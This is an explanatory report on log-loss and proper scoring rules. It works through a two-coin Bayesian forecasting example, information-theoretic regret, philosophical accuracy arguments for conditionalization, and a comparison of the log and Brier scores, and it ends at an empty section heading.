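# Log-loss as the measure of prediction quality, and regret against a better-informed predictor

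## Scoring a sequence of probability forecasts

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an event. A single outcome cannot prove such a forecast right or wrong. A dry day, for example, does not contradict a forecast that gave rain a probability of 0.7. Forecasts are therefore judged with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome that followed into a number. One of the oldest is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher scores are better. Its negative is the log-loss. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* that log-loss is the main loss function used to train deep neural networks.

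The score is useful for comparing forecasters who know different things. A forecaster maximizes their expected score by reporting honest probabilities. When one forecaster lacks knowledge that another has, standard quantities from information theory give how much lower the first forecaster's expected score is.

### Origins

Scoring rules of this kind began in meteorology. In 1950 Glenn Brier, looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game, proposed penalising the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). The logarithmic rule followed two years later, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit it to the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), which came out of a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in Cambridge, suggests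 a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentions a connection with information theory.

*Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) describes Good's discussion of fees, in which a forecaster receives log(*bp*) if an event with stated probability *p* occurs and log(*b*(1 − *p*)) if it does not. The constant *b* is meant to stop a forecaster from profiting in the long run by quoting only the average frequency. For an event that happens half the time, *b* = 2 achieves this, since a forecast of 0.5 then pays log(2 × 0.5) = 0. Because log(*bp*) = log *b* + log *p*, the constant adds the same amount to every forecaster's fee and does not affect their ranking. Most later definitions omit it.

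The more recent setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, observes what follows and tries to collect as much reward as it can. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) treat prediction as a special case. The agent's action is a probability distribution over the next outcome, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. It tries to maximize its average reward over an unlimited future. They study agents that have limited computing power and never finish learning. Jeon and Van Roy use almost the same set-up to study a learner without computational limits, and ask how well any learner could do with the data it has.

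### Two coins in a bag

A bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin that look alike. One kind lands heads with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Someone draws one coin and tosses it repeatedly. Before each toss, an agent (a person or a program) states a probability of heads.

The outcomes of the tosses are $Y_1, Y_2, \ldots$. The history $H_t$ consists of the first $t$ outcomes, so $H_0$ is empty. In a richer problem, the history would also include anything else the agent had observed, such as today's air pressure when forecasting tomorrow's rain. After seeing $H_t$, the agent states its predictive distribution $P_t$, which gives a probability for each possible value of the next outcome $Y_{t+1}$. The forecast does not affect the toss. For a coin, one number is enough, because a forecast of 0.6 for heads leaves 0.4 for tails.

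An agent can choose $P_t$ in any way it likes, such as saying 0.5 every time or copying the last outcome. The rest of this report refers to one particular method, which uses Bayes' rule. Before the first toss, someone who knows the contents of the bag gives each kind of coin a probability of 0.5. These probabilities are the prior. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which is the probability of each kind of coin given the tosses so far. To compute it, we multiply each coin's prior probability by the probability that such a coin would have produced those tosses, then rescale the two products so that they sum to one. After a single head, the products are 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and rescaling gives a posterior of 0.75 for the heads-heavy coin and 0.25 for the other.

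The posterior is about the coin, and the agent has to forecast a toss. So it averages the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighting each by its posterior probability:

$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625.$$

This average is the posterior predictive probability, and $P^*_t$ stands for the distribution it belongs to. In the two-coin problem it has a simple form. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.75 coin by three and each tail divides them by three, so the order of the tosses does not matter. All that counts is the number of heads minus the number of tails, $d$:

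$$P^*_t(\text{heads}) = 0.25 + 0.5 \times \frac{3^d}{3^d + 1}.$$

With no tosses, or equal numbers of heads and tails, the formula gives 0.5. A lead of one head gives 0.625 and a lead of two gives 0.7. The forecast never exceeds 0.75, however long the run of heads, because no coin in the bag has a higher probability of heads than that.

A different prior would give different forecasts from the same tosses. Kumar and colleagues work with coins whose probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally plausible at the start. Under that prior, one head moves the forecast from 0.5 to 2/3, and a second head moves it to 3/4. They take probabilities to express the agent designer's uncertainty. This matters a good deal for electricity prices, their running example, but hardly at all for the bag, where anyone who knows the contents and the way of drawing will agree on the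 prior.

They also observe that the tosses can be described without mentioning the coin. A rule that gives the probability of the next outcome for every possible history, like the formula above, generates tosses that nobody could tell apart from those of a coin drawn from the bag. Only one such rule describes the tosses, but it can be split into a hidden quantity and a prior over that quantity in more than one way.

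This report follows Kumar and colleagues in writing $P^*_t$ for the posterior predictive distribution. Jeon and Van Roy write $\hat{P}_t$ for that distribution and use $P^*_t$ for the forecast of someone who knows the hidden quantity. In the bag example, that forecast would be 0.75 or 0.25 from the first toss.

### The log reward

When the coin lands, the agent receives the log reward

$$\ln P_t(Y_{t+1}),$$

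the natural logarithm of the probability it had given to the side that came up. Probabilities are at most one, so the reward is never positive, and the best possible result is zero, for an agent that was certain and right. A few forecasts show how the rewards run.

| Stated probability of heads | Reward if heads | Reward if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.625 | −0.470 | −0.981 |
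| 0.75 | −0.288 | −1.386 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | −4.605 |
| 1 | 0 | −∞ |

A forecast of 0.5 for heads scores −0.693 however the coin lands. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.588 if the coin lands heads and loses 1.609 if it lands tails. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 gains less than 0.1 more for heads and loses another 2.3 for tails. An agent that gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and its total stays there however well it forecasts afterward. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this severe penalty as a reason to choose the logarithm when the person paying for forecasts cares about the difference between a very low probability and an extremely low one. The penalty gives the expert a reason to think hard before ruling something out.

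Papers differ on the sign of the score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that better forecasts score higher in an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery but lower in most recent work. "Log reward" always means the version in which higher is better, and "log-loss" is the same number with the sign reversed. Natural logarithms give scores in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A forecast of 0.5 has a log-loss of about 0.693 nats, or one bit.

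### Rewards over a sequence

Suppose the first three tosses are heads, heads, tails, and the agent forecasts with $P^*_t$. It gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss, 0.625 on the second and 0.7 on the third, so its probability for tails on the third toss is 0.3. Its rewards are −0.693, −0.470 and −1.204, which sum to −2.367.

The sum has a meaning of its own. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the numbers inside them, and 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.09375. That product is the probability of the whole sequence heads, heads, tails under the agent's way of forecasting. Going through the bag gives the same answer: the heads-heavy coin produces the sequence with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1406, the other coin with probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.0469, and the average of the two is 0.09375. In general, for any agent that forecasts one step at a time,

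$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ln P_t(Y_{t+1}) = \ln P(Y_1, \ldots, Y_T),$$

where $P$ on the right is the probability of the entire sequence that the agent's one-step forecasts imply. This is the definition of conditional probability with a logarithm applied to it. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* draws out the consequence: any probability distribution over whole sequences is also a strategy for predicting them one outcome at a time, and its total log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the sequence that occurred. It makes no difference whether a judge scores the agent after every toss or once at the end.

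The total log-loss is also a code length, because any distribution over sequences has a lossless code in which the length of each sequence's encoding is minus the logarithm of its probability (Grünwald and Roos, 2019, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*).

An agent that forecasts 0.5 every time scores 3 × (−0.693) = −2.079 on heads, heads, tails, which is better than the −2.367 of the agent that used Bayes' rule. After two heads, the Bayesian agent assigned tails a probability below 0.5, so it lost more on the third toss. Over three tosses, the Bayesian agent does worse more often than not. It does better only if all three tosses agree, which has probability 0.4375, and it then scores −1.520. On every other sequence it scores −2.367.

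A single run of tosses is therefore a poor basis for ranking agents, and the theory works with expectations. The expectation of a quantity is its average over everything that could happen, each case weighted by its probability. For the Bayesian agent that is

$$0.4375 \times (-1.520) + 0.5625 \times (-2.367) = -1.996,$$

against −2.079 for the agent that always says 0.5. The Bayesian agent loses the comparison more often than it wins, but by smaller amounts. With a different prior the Bayesian agent would make different forecasts and its expectation would change, while the agent that always says 0.5 collects −2.079 under any prior.

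### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

The analysis below relies mainly on three quantities from information theory, each of which is an expected log-loss or a difference between two expected log-losses.

The entropy of a variable is the expected log-loss of someone who predicts it with its true probabilities. For a variable $Y$ with distribution $P$,

$$\mathrm{H}(Y) = -\sum_y P(y) \ln P(y).$$

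A forecaster who knows the coin is the one that lands heads with probability 0.75 will forecast 0.75. The log-loss is then 0.288 nats on heads and 1.386 nats on tails, so the expected log-loss is 0.562 nats. This is the entropy of the 0.75 coin and, by symmetry, of the 0.25 coin. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the highest possible for two outcomes, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Entropy measures the unpredictability that remains when the forecaster has the probabilities right. It also bounds code length. Jeon and Van Roy give the standard theorem that the best code for single outcomes needs, on average, at least the entropy and at most one bit more.

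The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the expected extra log-loss from predicting with a distribution $Q$ when outcomes follow $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

If the agent forecasts 0.5 for the 0.75 coin, its expected log-loss is 0.693 nats. Forecasting 0.75 would have given 0.562. The difference, 0.131 nats, is the KL divergence of the forecast from the truth, written KL(0.75‖0.5). The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the forecast gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under the true distribution.

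The KL divergence measures a kind of distance between two distributions, but its value depends on which one is true. Forecasting heads with probability 0.75 for a fair coin adds 0.144 nats per toss to the expected log-loss, compared with forecasting the true probability. This is slightly more than the loss added by forecasting 0.5 for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75.

The same 0.131 appears in gambling. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) considers a bettor who follows the rule that J. L. Kelly published in 1956. At even odds, a bettor who thinks heads has probability $p$ stakes a fraction $2p - 1$ of their money on it. With the 0.75 coin, the bettor stakes half their money on each toss, and the logarithm of their wealth grows by 0.131 per toss on average. This growth rate equals the gap in expected log reward between the bettor and a bookmaker whose odds imply a probability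 of 0.5.

Waghmare and Ziegel define an entropy and a divergence this way for every scoring rule. The entropy is the expected loss of a correct forecast, and the divergence is the excess loss of any other forecast. For the logarithmic score, these are the two quantities above.

Mutual information is the expected fall in log-loss about one variable from learning another. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{I}(B;C) = \mathrm{H}(B) - \mathrm{H}(B|C),$$

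where the conditional entropy $\mathrm{H}(B|C)$ is the expected log-loss about $B$ of someone who knows $C$ and predicts as well as that knowledge allows. Before the first toss, an agent that does not know which coin came out of the bag can do no better than 0.5 and expects to lose 0.693. If someone told it which coin it was, it would expect to lose 0.562. The mutual information between the coin and the first toss is therefore 0.131 nats.

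Mutual information is symmetric, which we can check in the bag example by having the agent guess the coin from the toss. Before the toss, the two kinds of coin are equally likely, so the expected log-loss about the coin is 0.693 nats. After one toss, whichever way it lands, the posterior is 0.75 for one kind and 0.25 for the other, and the expected log-loss is 0.562 nats. Seeing the toss therefore reduces the expected log-loss about the coin by 0.131 nats, the same amount by which knowing the coin reduces the expected log-loss about the toss.

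One toss also carries information about the next, though less. After seeing the first outcome, the agent gives the same side a probability of 0.625 on the second toss, which lowers its expected log-loss on that toss from 0.693 to 0.662. The mutual information between the two tosses is thus 0.032 nats, about a quarter of what the agent would gain from being told which coin is being tossed.

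## Why the Bayesian prediction earns the highest expected reward

Suppose the first toss of the coin from the bag lands heads. Three forecasts for the second toss look defensible. The coin is probably the heads-heavy one, which suggests 0.75. One toss is thin evidence, which is a reason to stay at 0.5. Bayes' rule gives 0.625, and under the prior that is the probability that the second toss lands heads. An agent that states a probability $q$ of heads therefore has an expected reward of

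$$0.625 \ln q + 0.375 \ln(1-q).$$

| Stated probability of heads | Expected reward | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.032 |
| 0.6 | −0.663 | 0.001 |
| 0.625 | −0.662 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.700 | 0.038 |
| 0.9 | −0.929 | 0.268 |

Forecasting 0.75 earns a lower expected reward than ignoring the first toss. If the coin is the heads-heavy one, the expected reward is −0.562, the highest any forecast can earn with that coin. But there is still a 0.25 probability that it is the other coin, and then the expected reward is −1.112.

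### Gibbs' inequality

In the table, no forecast beats the true probability. The same holds for any number of outcomes, by a result that bears the name of the nineteenth-century physicist J. Willard Gibbs. If outcomes follow a distribution $P$, then for every distribution $Q$,

$$\sum_y P(y) \ln Q(y) \;\le\; \sum_y P(y) \ln P(y),$$

and the two sides are equal only if $Q = P$. The right side minus the left is KL(P‖Q), so the inequality amounts to the claim that KL divergence is never negative.

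The proof relies on the shape of the logarithm. Its graph flattens as it rises, so a straight line joining two points on the graph lies below it. It follows that the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the two agree only when all the numbers are the same. Now take the ratio $Q(y)/P(y)$ for every outcome that has positive probability under $P$, and average with weights $P(y)$:

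$$\sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} \;\le\; \ln \sum_y P(y)\,\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} \;=\; \ln \sum_{y:\,P(y)>0} Q(y) \;\le\; \ln 1 = 0.$$

The left side is the expected reward from forecasting $Q$ minus the expected reward from forecasting $P$, so $Q$ cannot do better than $P$. The two tie only if the ratio is the same for every outcome and $Q$ assigns no probability to outcomes that have zero probability under $P$. Both distributions then sum to one over the same outcomes, so the ratio is one and $Q = P$.

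With a forecast of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.625, the ratios are 0.8 for heads and 1.333 for tails. Their weighted average is exactly 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The weighted average of their logarithms is 0.625 × (−0.223) + 0.375 × 0.288 = −0.032, which is the shortfall in the table.

### The optimal predictor

Given the history $H_t$, the next outcome has distribution $P^*_t$ by definition. Putting $P^*_t$ and the agent's forecast $P_t$ into the inequality gives

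$$\mathbb{E}[\ln P_t(Y_{t+1}) \mid H_t] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\ln P^*_t(Y_{t+1}) \mid H_t] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(P^*_t \| P_t).$$

An agent's expected reward is the best possible expected reward minus the divergence of its forecast from $P^*_t$. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves this in a few lines, without assuming anything about how later outcomes depend on earlier ones, and then applies it to word sequences generated by a neural network.

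The optimal predictor reports $P^*_t$ after every history. It is optimal relative to a stated prior, since changing the prior changes $P^*_t$. Its expected reward is usually below zero because the tosses remain unpredictable to some degree. The agent's choice of forecast affects only the other term, the divergence. Small errors lower the expected reward very little. For example, reporting 0.6 instead of 0.625 lowers it by about a thousandth of a nat.

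When the prior concerns a hidden quantity θ, such as the type of coin, the laws of probability turn $P^*_t$ into an average:

$$P^*_t(y) = \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta \mid H_t)\, \mathbb{P}(Y_{t+1} = y \mid \theta, H_t).$$

This is the posterior-weighted average that gave 0.625 for the bag after one head. Neither coin in the bag lands heads with probability 0.625, so the agent earns the highest expected reward with a forecast that it knows is wrong for either coin. Jeon and Van Roy find that this same average, the posterior predictive distribution, also has the smallest expected divergence from the forecast of someone who knows θ.

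The same forecasts can also arise without a hidden quantity. Suppose an urn holds one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, reads it, and puts it back with another ball of the same kind. After one "heads", two of the three balls are marked "heads"; after two, three of the four are. These proportions match the forecasts of 2/3 and 3/4 for the coin whose probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1. Each sequence has the same probability under the urn as under that coin, yet nothing in the urn corresponds to an unknown bias. θ could even be the entire future sequence of tosses. Each hypothesis would then predict every toss with certainty, and all the uncertainty would be in the prior. All these descriptions have the same posterior predictive distribution, so the optimal predictor and its expected reward are the same in each.

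### Maximizing the total

An agent maximizing its total reward over many steps sometimes has to give up reward now to get more later. Kumar and colleagues describe an environment with two coins of unknown bias, in which the agent picks one to toss at each step. If the agent is rewarded for each head, it may benefit from tossing the coin that looks worse, because only tossing it can show whether it really is worse.

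A forecaster has no such dilemma, because it sees every outcome whatever it forecast. In the version of the problem that Kumar and colleagues use for prediction, the next outcome depends on past outcomes but not on past forecasts (a condition that fails when, say, a published forecast of a bank run helps to cause one). Let $S_T$ be the agent's total log reward over $T$ steps, and let $S^*_T$ be the optimal predictor's. Adding up the identity over these steps gives

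$$\mathbb{E}[S_T] = \mathbb{E}[S^*_T] - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P^*_t \| P_t)\right].$$

Each divergence depends on only one forecast, so the agent can minimize the divergences separately. Reporting $P^*_t$ every time makes them all zero. This maximizes the total expected reward for any number of tosses, even if the agent doesn't know that number in advance.

Over three tosses from the bag, the Bayesian agent had an expected total of −1.996, against −2.079 for the agent that always forecasts 0.5. The identity splits this gap of 0.083 by toss. The first toss contributes nothing because both agents forecast 0.5. The second contributes 0.032. On the third, the Bayesian agent forecasts 0.7 for one side if the first two tosses agreed and 0.5 if they did not, which contributes 0.051 on average.

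For any fixed number of steps, an agent can match this total only by making the same forecasts as the optimal predictor after every history that could occur. The average over an unlimited future does not require this. An agent could forecast 0.5 for the first 10,000 tosses and $P^*_t$ from then on, and its long-run average would be as high as the optimal predictor's. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their objective.

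### Three meanings of "optimal"

So far, "optimal" has meant best in expectation under the prior. It can also mean best in expectation given the true chances, as the forecasts would be if the forecaster knew which coin was being tossed. Jeon, Lee and colleagues call such a forecaster "omniscient", although it still cannot foresee the toss. Finally, "optimal" can mean best on the outcomes that occurred, in which case the best forecast gives probability 1 to the side that came up on each toss and earns a reward of zero.

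Suppose the coin from the bag is the tails-heavy one, but it lands heads twice in a row. The table shows how three forecasts for the second toss score by each standard.

| Stated probability of heads | Expected reward under the prior | Expected reward given the true coin | Reward on the toss that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | −0.662 | −0.853 | −0.470 |
| 0.25 | −0.974 | −0.562 | −1.386 |
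| 1 | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |

A different prediction scores highest in each column. An agent that has seen one head can work out the column for the prior, but to use the others it would need to know which coin it has or how the next toss will land.

The Bayesian agent has been unlucky here. Given the true coin, its forecast of 0.625 is worse than 0.5, which would have had an expected reward of −0.693. The first toss points to the wrong coin a quarter of the time, and moving from 0.5 to 0.625 then lowers the expected reward by 0.160. In the other three quarters of cases, the move raises it by 0.095. The average gain is therefore 0.75 × 0.095 − 0.25 × 0.160 = 0.032, which is the advantage of 0.625 over 0.5 in the first table.

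The best forecaster in hindsight is a more useful standard when chosen from a limited set, such as forecasters who state the same probability every time. If the tosses land heads, heads, tails, the best of these gives heads a probability of 2/3 and scores −1.910, well above the Bayesian agent's −2.367, but nobody could have known to choose 2/3 before the tosses.

### The accuracy argument for updating by Bayes' rule

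The results above concern what an agent should report if it wants log reward. Philosophers have used similar mathematics to argue about what a person should believe. They defend conditionalization, a rule for updating credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Under this rule, when you learn *E*, your new credence in every claim should equal your old credence in it given *E*. Peter M. Brown gave a practical argument for the rule in 1976, based on the expected payoff of the choices people make after updating. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) replaced payoffs with the accuracy of the credences themselves. Their argument, with the assumptions that later writers made explicit, runs as follows.

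1. Credences are good to the extent that they are accurate, meaning close to the truth.
2. The measure of accuracy is strictly proper. Anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to be more accurate than any others.
3. Before the evidence arrives, the person has a list of propositions, exactly one of which is true, and is certain of learning which one it is and nothing more.
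4. A plan for updating must prescribe the same credences in any two situations in which the person has the same evidence.
5. A rational person adopts the plan with the highest expected accuracy, judged by their present credences.
6. Someone who ought to plan to update in a certain way ought to update in that way when the evidence comes.

The conclusion is that a rational person conditionalizes. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a short proof of the mathematical part. For any proposition on the list, the person's credences given that proposition obey the laws of probability, so by strict propriety they have the highest expected accuracy when we calculate the expectation with those same credences. To find the expected accuracy of a whole plan, we weight its expected accuracy for each proposition by the person's credence in that proposition and add the results. A plan that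 conditionalizes in every case therefore has higher expected accuracy than any plan that does not. With the two coins, the list is "heads" and "tails", and the best plan is to forecast 0.625 after heads and 0.375 after tails. The logarithmic score is strictly proper by Gibbs' inequality, though other scores are strictly proper too.

Without the restriction on plans, the hindsight standard would earn the highest expected reward. Topey, in *Best Laid Plans*, calls this plan the "truth rule" because it assigns credence 1 to whatever is true and 0 to whatever is false. Greaves and Wallace exclude it because nobody can respond to information they do not have. As Topey observes, they otherwise imagine people without cognitive limits, who can carry out any plan that depends only on their evidence. Miriam Schoenfield and Robert Steel have objected that real people often have reason to expect that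 they will carry out a plan incorrectly, and should judge it by the credences they would end up with after adopting it. Topey proves that judging plans this way leads to the same rule as Greaves and Wallace's method, provided the set of available plans stays the same. Topey therefore locates any fault in the argument in Greaves and Wallace's assumptions about what people are able to do.

The assumption about evidence is also stronger than it looks. A friend might watch the first toss and announce the result only if it is heads. If the agent treats silence as no evidence, it has nothing to conditionalize on and its forecast stays at 0.5. It would do better to infer from the silence that the coin landed tails, and forecast 0.375. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that someone who learns *P* should in general conditionalize on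 the fact that they learned *P*. The two rules coincide when the assumption about evidence holds. It holds in the forecasting problem as long as the history records everything the agent observed, including silences, because exactly one history can occur and the agent knows which one did. Outside such problems the assumption is contentious. According to *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, an accuracy argument works only if people are certain that their evidence is always true and that they can always tell what it is, which conflicts with the view that evidence can consist of facts about the outside world.

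Most of the recent dispute concerns the step from planning to acting. A person who has just seen a head knows something that their old credences leave out, so it is unclear why they should still rely on those credences. In 2010, Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proposed an argument that doesn't require a plan. Once the evidence is in, the person uses the old credences to compute expected accuracy, but counts only the possibilities that the evidence leaves open, and conditionalization again comes out best. Gallow, in *Learning & Value Change*, objects that existing accuracy arguments presuppose norms about evidence, which a concern for accuracy alone cannot justify. In Gallow's alternative, learning changes how the person values accuracy, so that all credences count as equally good in the possibilities the evidence excludes.

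Pettigrew accepted this criticism for a time but returned to the earlier argument in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023). Pettigrew argues that someone who cares about accuracy cares about how accurate they actually are, and evidence shows which possibilities are not actual. That gives them a reason to disregard those possibilities, even if they don't separately care about evidence. The reply seems right to me, but it depends on the evidence being true.

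One can also question the demand to maximize *expected* accuracy, since some decision theorists allow people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports that Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow reworked Greaves and Wallace's argument with a risk-sensitive rule of this kind and obtained a different way of updating.

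### The own-lights objection

The expected accuracy in this argument comes from the person's own credences, just as the expected reward in the coin problem comes from the prior. Critics object that anyone with coherent credences will pass such a test. Suppose one agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that the coin is heads-heavy and another starts with 0.1. After both see a head and apply Bayes' rule, they assign probabilities of 0.732 and 0.375 to heads on the next toss. Each expects to outscore the other on that toss by more than 0.25 nats.

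The objection is stronger for sequences of forecasts, because any agent's one-step forecasts imply a probability for every whole sequence, and the agent is the optimal predictor if we take those probabilities as the prior. For example, an agent that always forecasts 0.5 is optimal for someone certain that the coin is fair, and one that gives 0.9 to whichever side came up last is optimal for someone who expects long runs. Every forecaster is therefore optimal under some prior, so calling one optimal is informative only if we state the prior.

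The philosopher David Lewis discussed a version of the problem in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He called a method of prediction immodest if someone who used it to estimate the accuracy of various methods would rate it at least as high as any rival. Lewis conceded that immodesty is "too easy to come by" to count as a reason for trusting a method. But a method that lacks it should be distrusted, because anyone who relied on it would estimate that a rival was more accurate, and so ought to switch.

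On this view immodesty is a minimum requirement, and Lewis gave an example of an unreasonable method that meets it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised a family of methods that mix the observed frequency of an outcome with an even split between the possible outcomes, where a number λ sets the weight of the even split. Under Lewis's assumptions exactly one member of the family is immodest, and sometimes it is the one with λ = 0, which uses the observed frequency alone. After a single head, that method gives heads a probability of 1, so if the next toss were a tail, the log reward would be minus infinity. Lewis took the example as a reason to reconsider the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy.

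Another reply is that the accuracy argument only concerns how to change credences, which can be justified without the expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a 2020 result by Ray Briggs and Pettigrew, which shows that if a person's plan departs from conditionalization, some other pair of prior and plan has a higher combined accuracy in every possible state of the world. The person can recognize that as a defect without trusting anyone's probabilities. No such pair exists for someone who plans to conditionalize, whatever their prior, so the result supports Bayes' rule but leaves the choice of prior open.

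Some philosophers have tried to narrow that choice. Pettigrew showed in 2016 that a person who wants the best worst case must begin with equal credence in every possible state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that most people would find this attitude too cautious. It would lead someone to prefer a certain £2 to a gamble that pays £1 or £1,000,000 depending on whether the number of stars in the universe is even or odd. Equal credences also prevent a person from learning from coin tosses if the possible states are the sequences of tosses. After two heads, the sequences heads, heads, heads and heads, heads, tails are still equally probable, so the forecast for the third toss is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 after a thousand heads.

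Facts about chance constrain forecasts more firmly. An agent that forecasts 0.9 for a toss from the bag has an expected reward of −0.655 if the coin is heads-heavy and −1.753 if it is tails-heavy. A forecast of 0.75 would give −0.562 and −1.112, which is better with either coin, regardless of the agent's prior over the coins. Theorems by Pettigrew and Michael Nielsen, also in the encyclopedia entry, extend this reasoning to any strictly proper score that varies continuously with the credences. If someone's credences are not a weighted average of the possible chances, some weighted average of those chances has higher expected accuracy under every possible chance.

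In the bag example, this rules out forecasts above 0.75 or below 0.25, but it does not decide between the agents who forecast 0.732 and 0.375, since the first does better with the heads-heavy coin and the second with the other. Choosing between them requires knowing that the bag holds equal numbers of each kind, which neither agent's prior reflects. A forecaster of electricity prices has no such known proportions to check a prior against, so two careful people may start from different priors and each correctly call their own forecasts optimal.

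## Why the logarithm and not another honest score

By Gibbs' inequality, a forecaster who receives the log reward maximizes their expected reward by reporting the probabilities they believe. Many other scores also have this property, so it alone cannot justify choosing the logarithm. The main alternative is the Brier score, a squared penalty that Brier introduced in 1950. It equals $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability of an event and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 for rain receives a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not.

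If the event's true probability is $p$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster cannot change $p(1-p)$, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Its regret, the expected score lost by forecasting $q$ instead of $p$, is $(p-q)^2$, whereas the regret under the logarithmic score is the KL divergence.

With three or more outcomes, the Brier score adds the squared errors for all of them, where $y$ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the rest. With two outcomes, this sum is twice the penalty above, because both outcomes have the same squared error.

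### A different regret for every honest score

Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a general recipe for proper scores. For two outcomes, it starts with any curve $G(p)$ that bends upward everywhere between 0 and 1. To score a forecast $q$, we draw the tangent to the curve at $q$. The forecaster receives the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not, so the expected payment is the tangent's height at the true probability $p$. An honest forecaster expects the height of the curve itself. Since the curve lies above its tangents, any other forecast earns less, and the regret is the gap:

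$$G(p) - G(q) - (p-q)\,G'(q).$$

Every strictly proper score for two outcomes comes from such a curve. For the Brier score, the curve is $-p(1-p)$ and the gap is $(p-q)^2$. For the logarithm, the curve is the negative entropy and the gap is KL(p‖q).

When the error is small, the gap is about half the curve's second derivative times the squared error. The second derivative is 2 everywhere for the Brier score, but for the logarithm it is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at a probability of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01. The two scores can therefore rank two wrong forecasters differently.

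| Forecast | Regret, log score | Regret, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.051 | 0.0100 |
| 0.001 | 0.148 | 0.0024 |

Suppose an event has probability 0.05, and one forecaster says 0.15 while another says 0.001. On average, 0.15 scores better under the log score and 0.001 scores better under the Brier score. The forecaster who said 0.001 gains a little on the other each time the event fails to happen and loses a lot each time it happens. One occurrence cancels the gains from about 31 non-occurrences under the log score, but from only about 12 under the Brier score. The event fails to happen 19 times, on average, for every time it happens, which is too few to make up the loss under the log score but more than enough under the Brier score.

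Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, so the choice of score has to suit the application.

One way to choose a score is to consider which decisions the forecasts will guide. Suppose a flood would do damage worth 1, and sandbags costing $c$ would prevent it. The sandbags are worth buying if the probability of a flood exceeds $c$. If the true probability is 0.05, someone who trusts a forecast of 0.15 wastes money on sandbags that cost between 0.05 and 0.15. Someone who trusts a forecast of 0.001 fails to buy worthwhile sandbags that cost between 0.001 and 0.05. In either case, the expected loss is the difference between $c$ and 0.05.

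Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's 1989 theorem that a proper score for two outcomes is a weighted total of such losses over all values of $c$. The Brier score weights every $c$ equally, while the log score uses the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which is about nine times as large at $c = 0.01$ as at $c = 0.1$. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks this with a simulated betting game. For one way of combining forecasts, the weighted total and the shortfall in the game were both 0.0891 bits per round.

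A user whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 thus has good reason to prefer the Brier score, while someone deciding on cheap precautions against rare disasters has reason to prefer the logarithm. Waghmare and Ziegel report that both are used in practice, the log score by the forecasting site Metaculus and the Brier score by Good Judgment Open. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes a benchmark for forecasts by language models, also uses Brier.

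### Scoring only the probability of what happened

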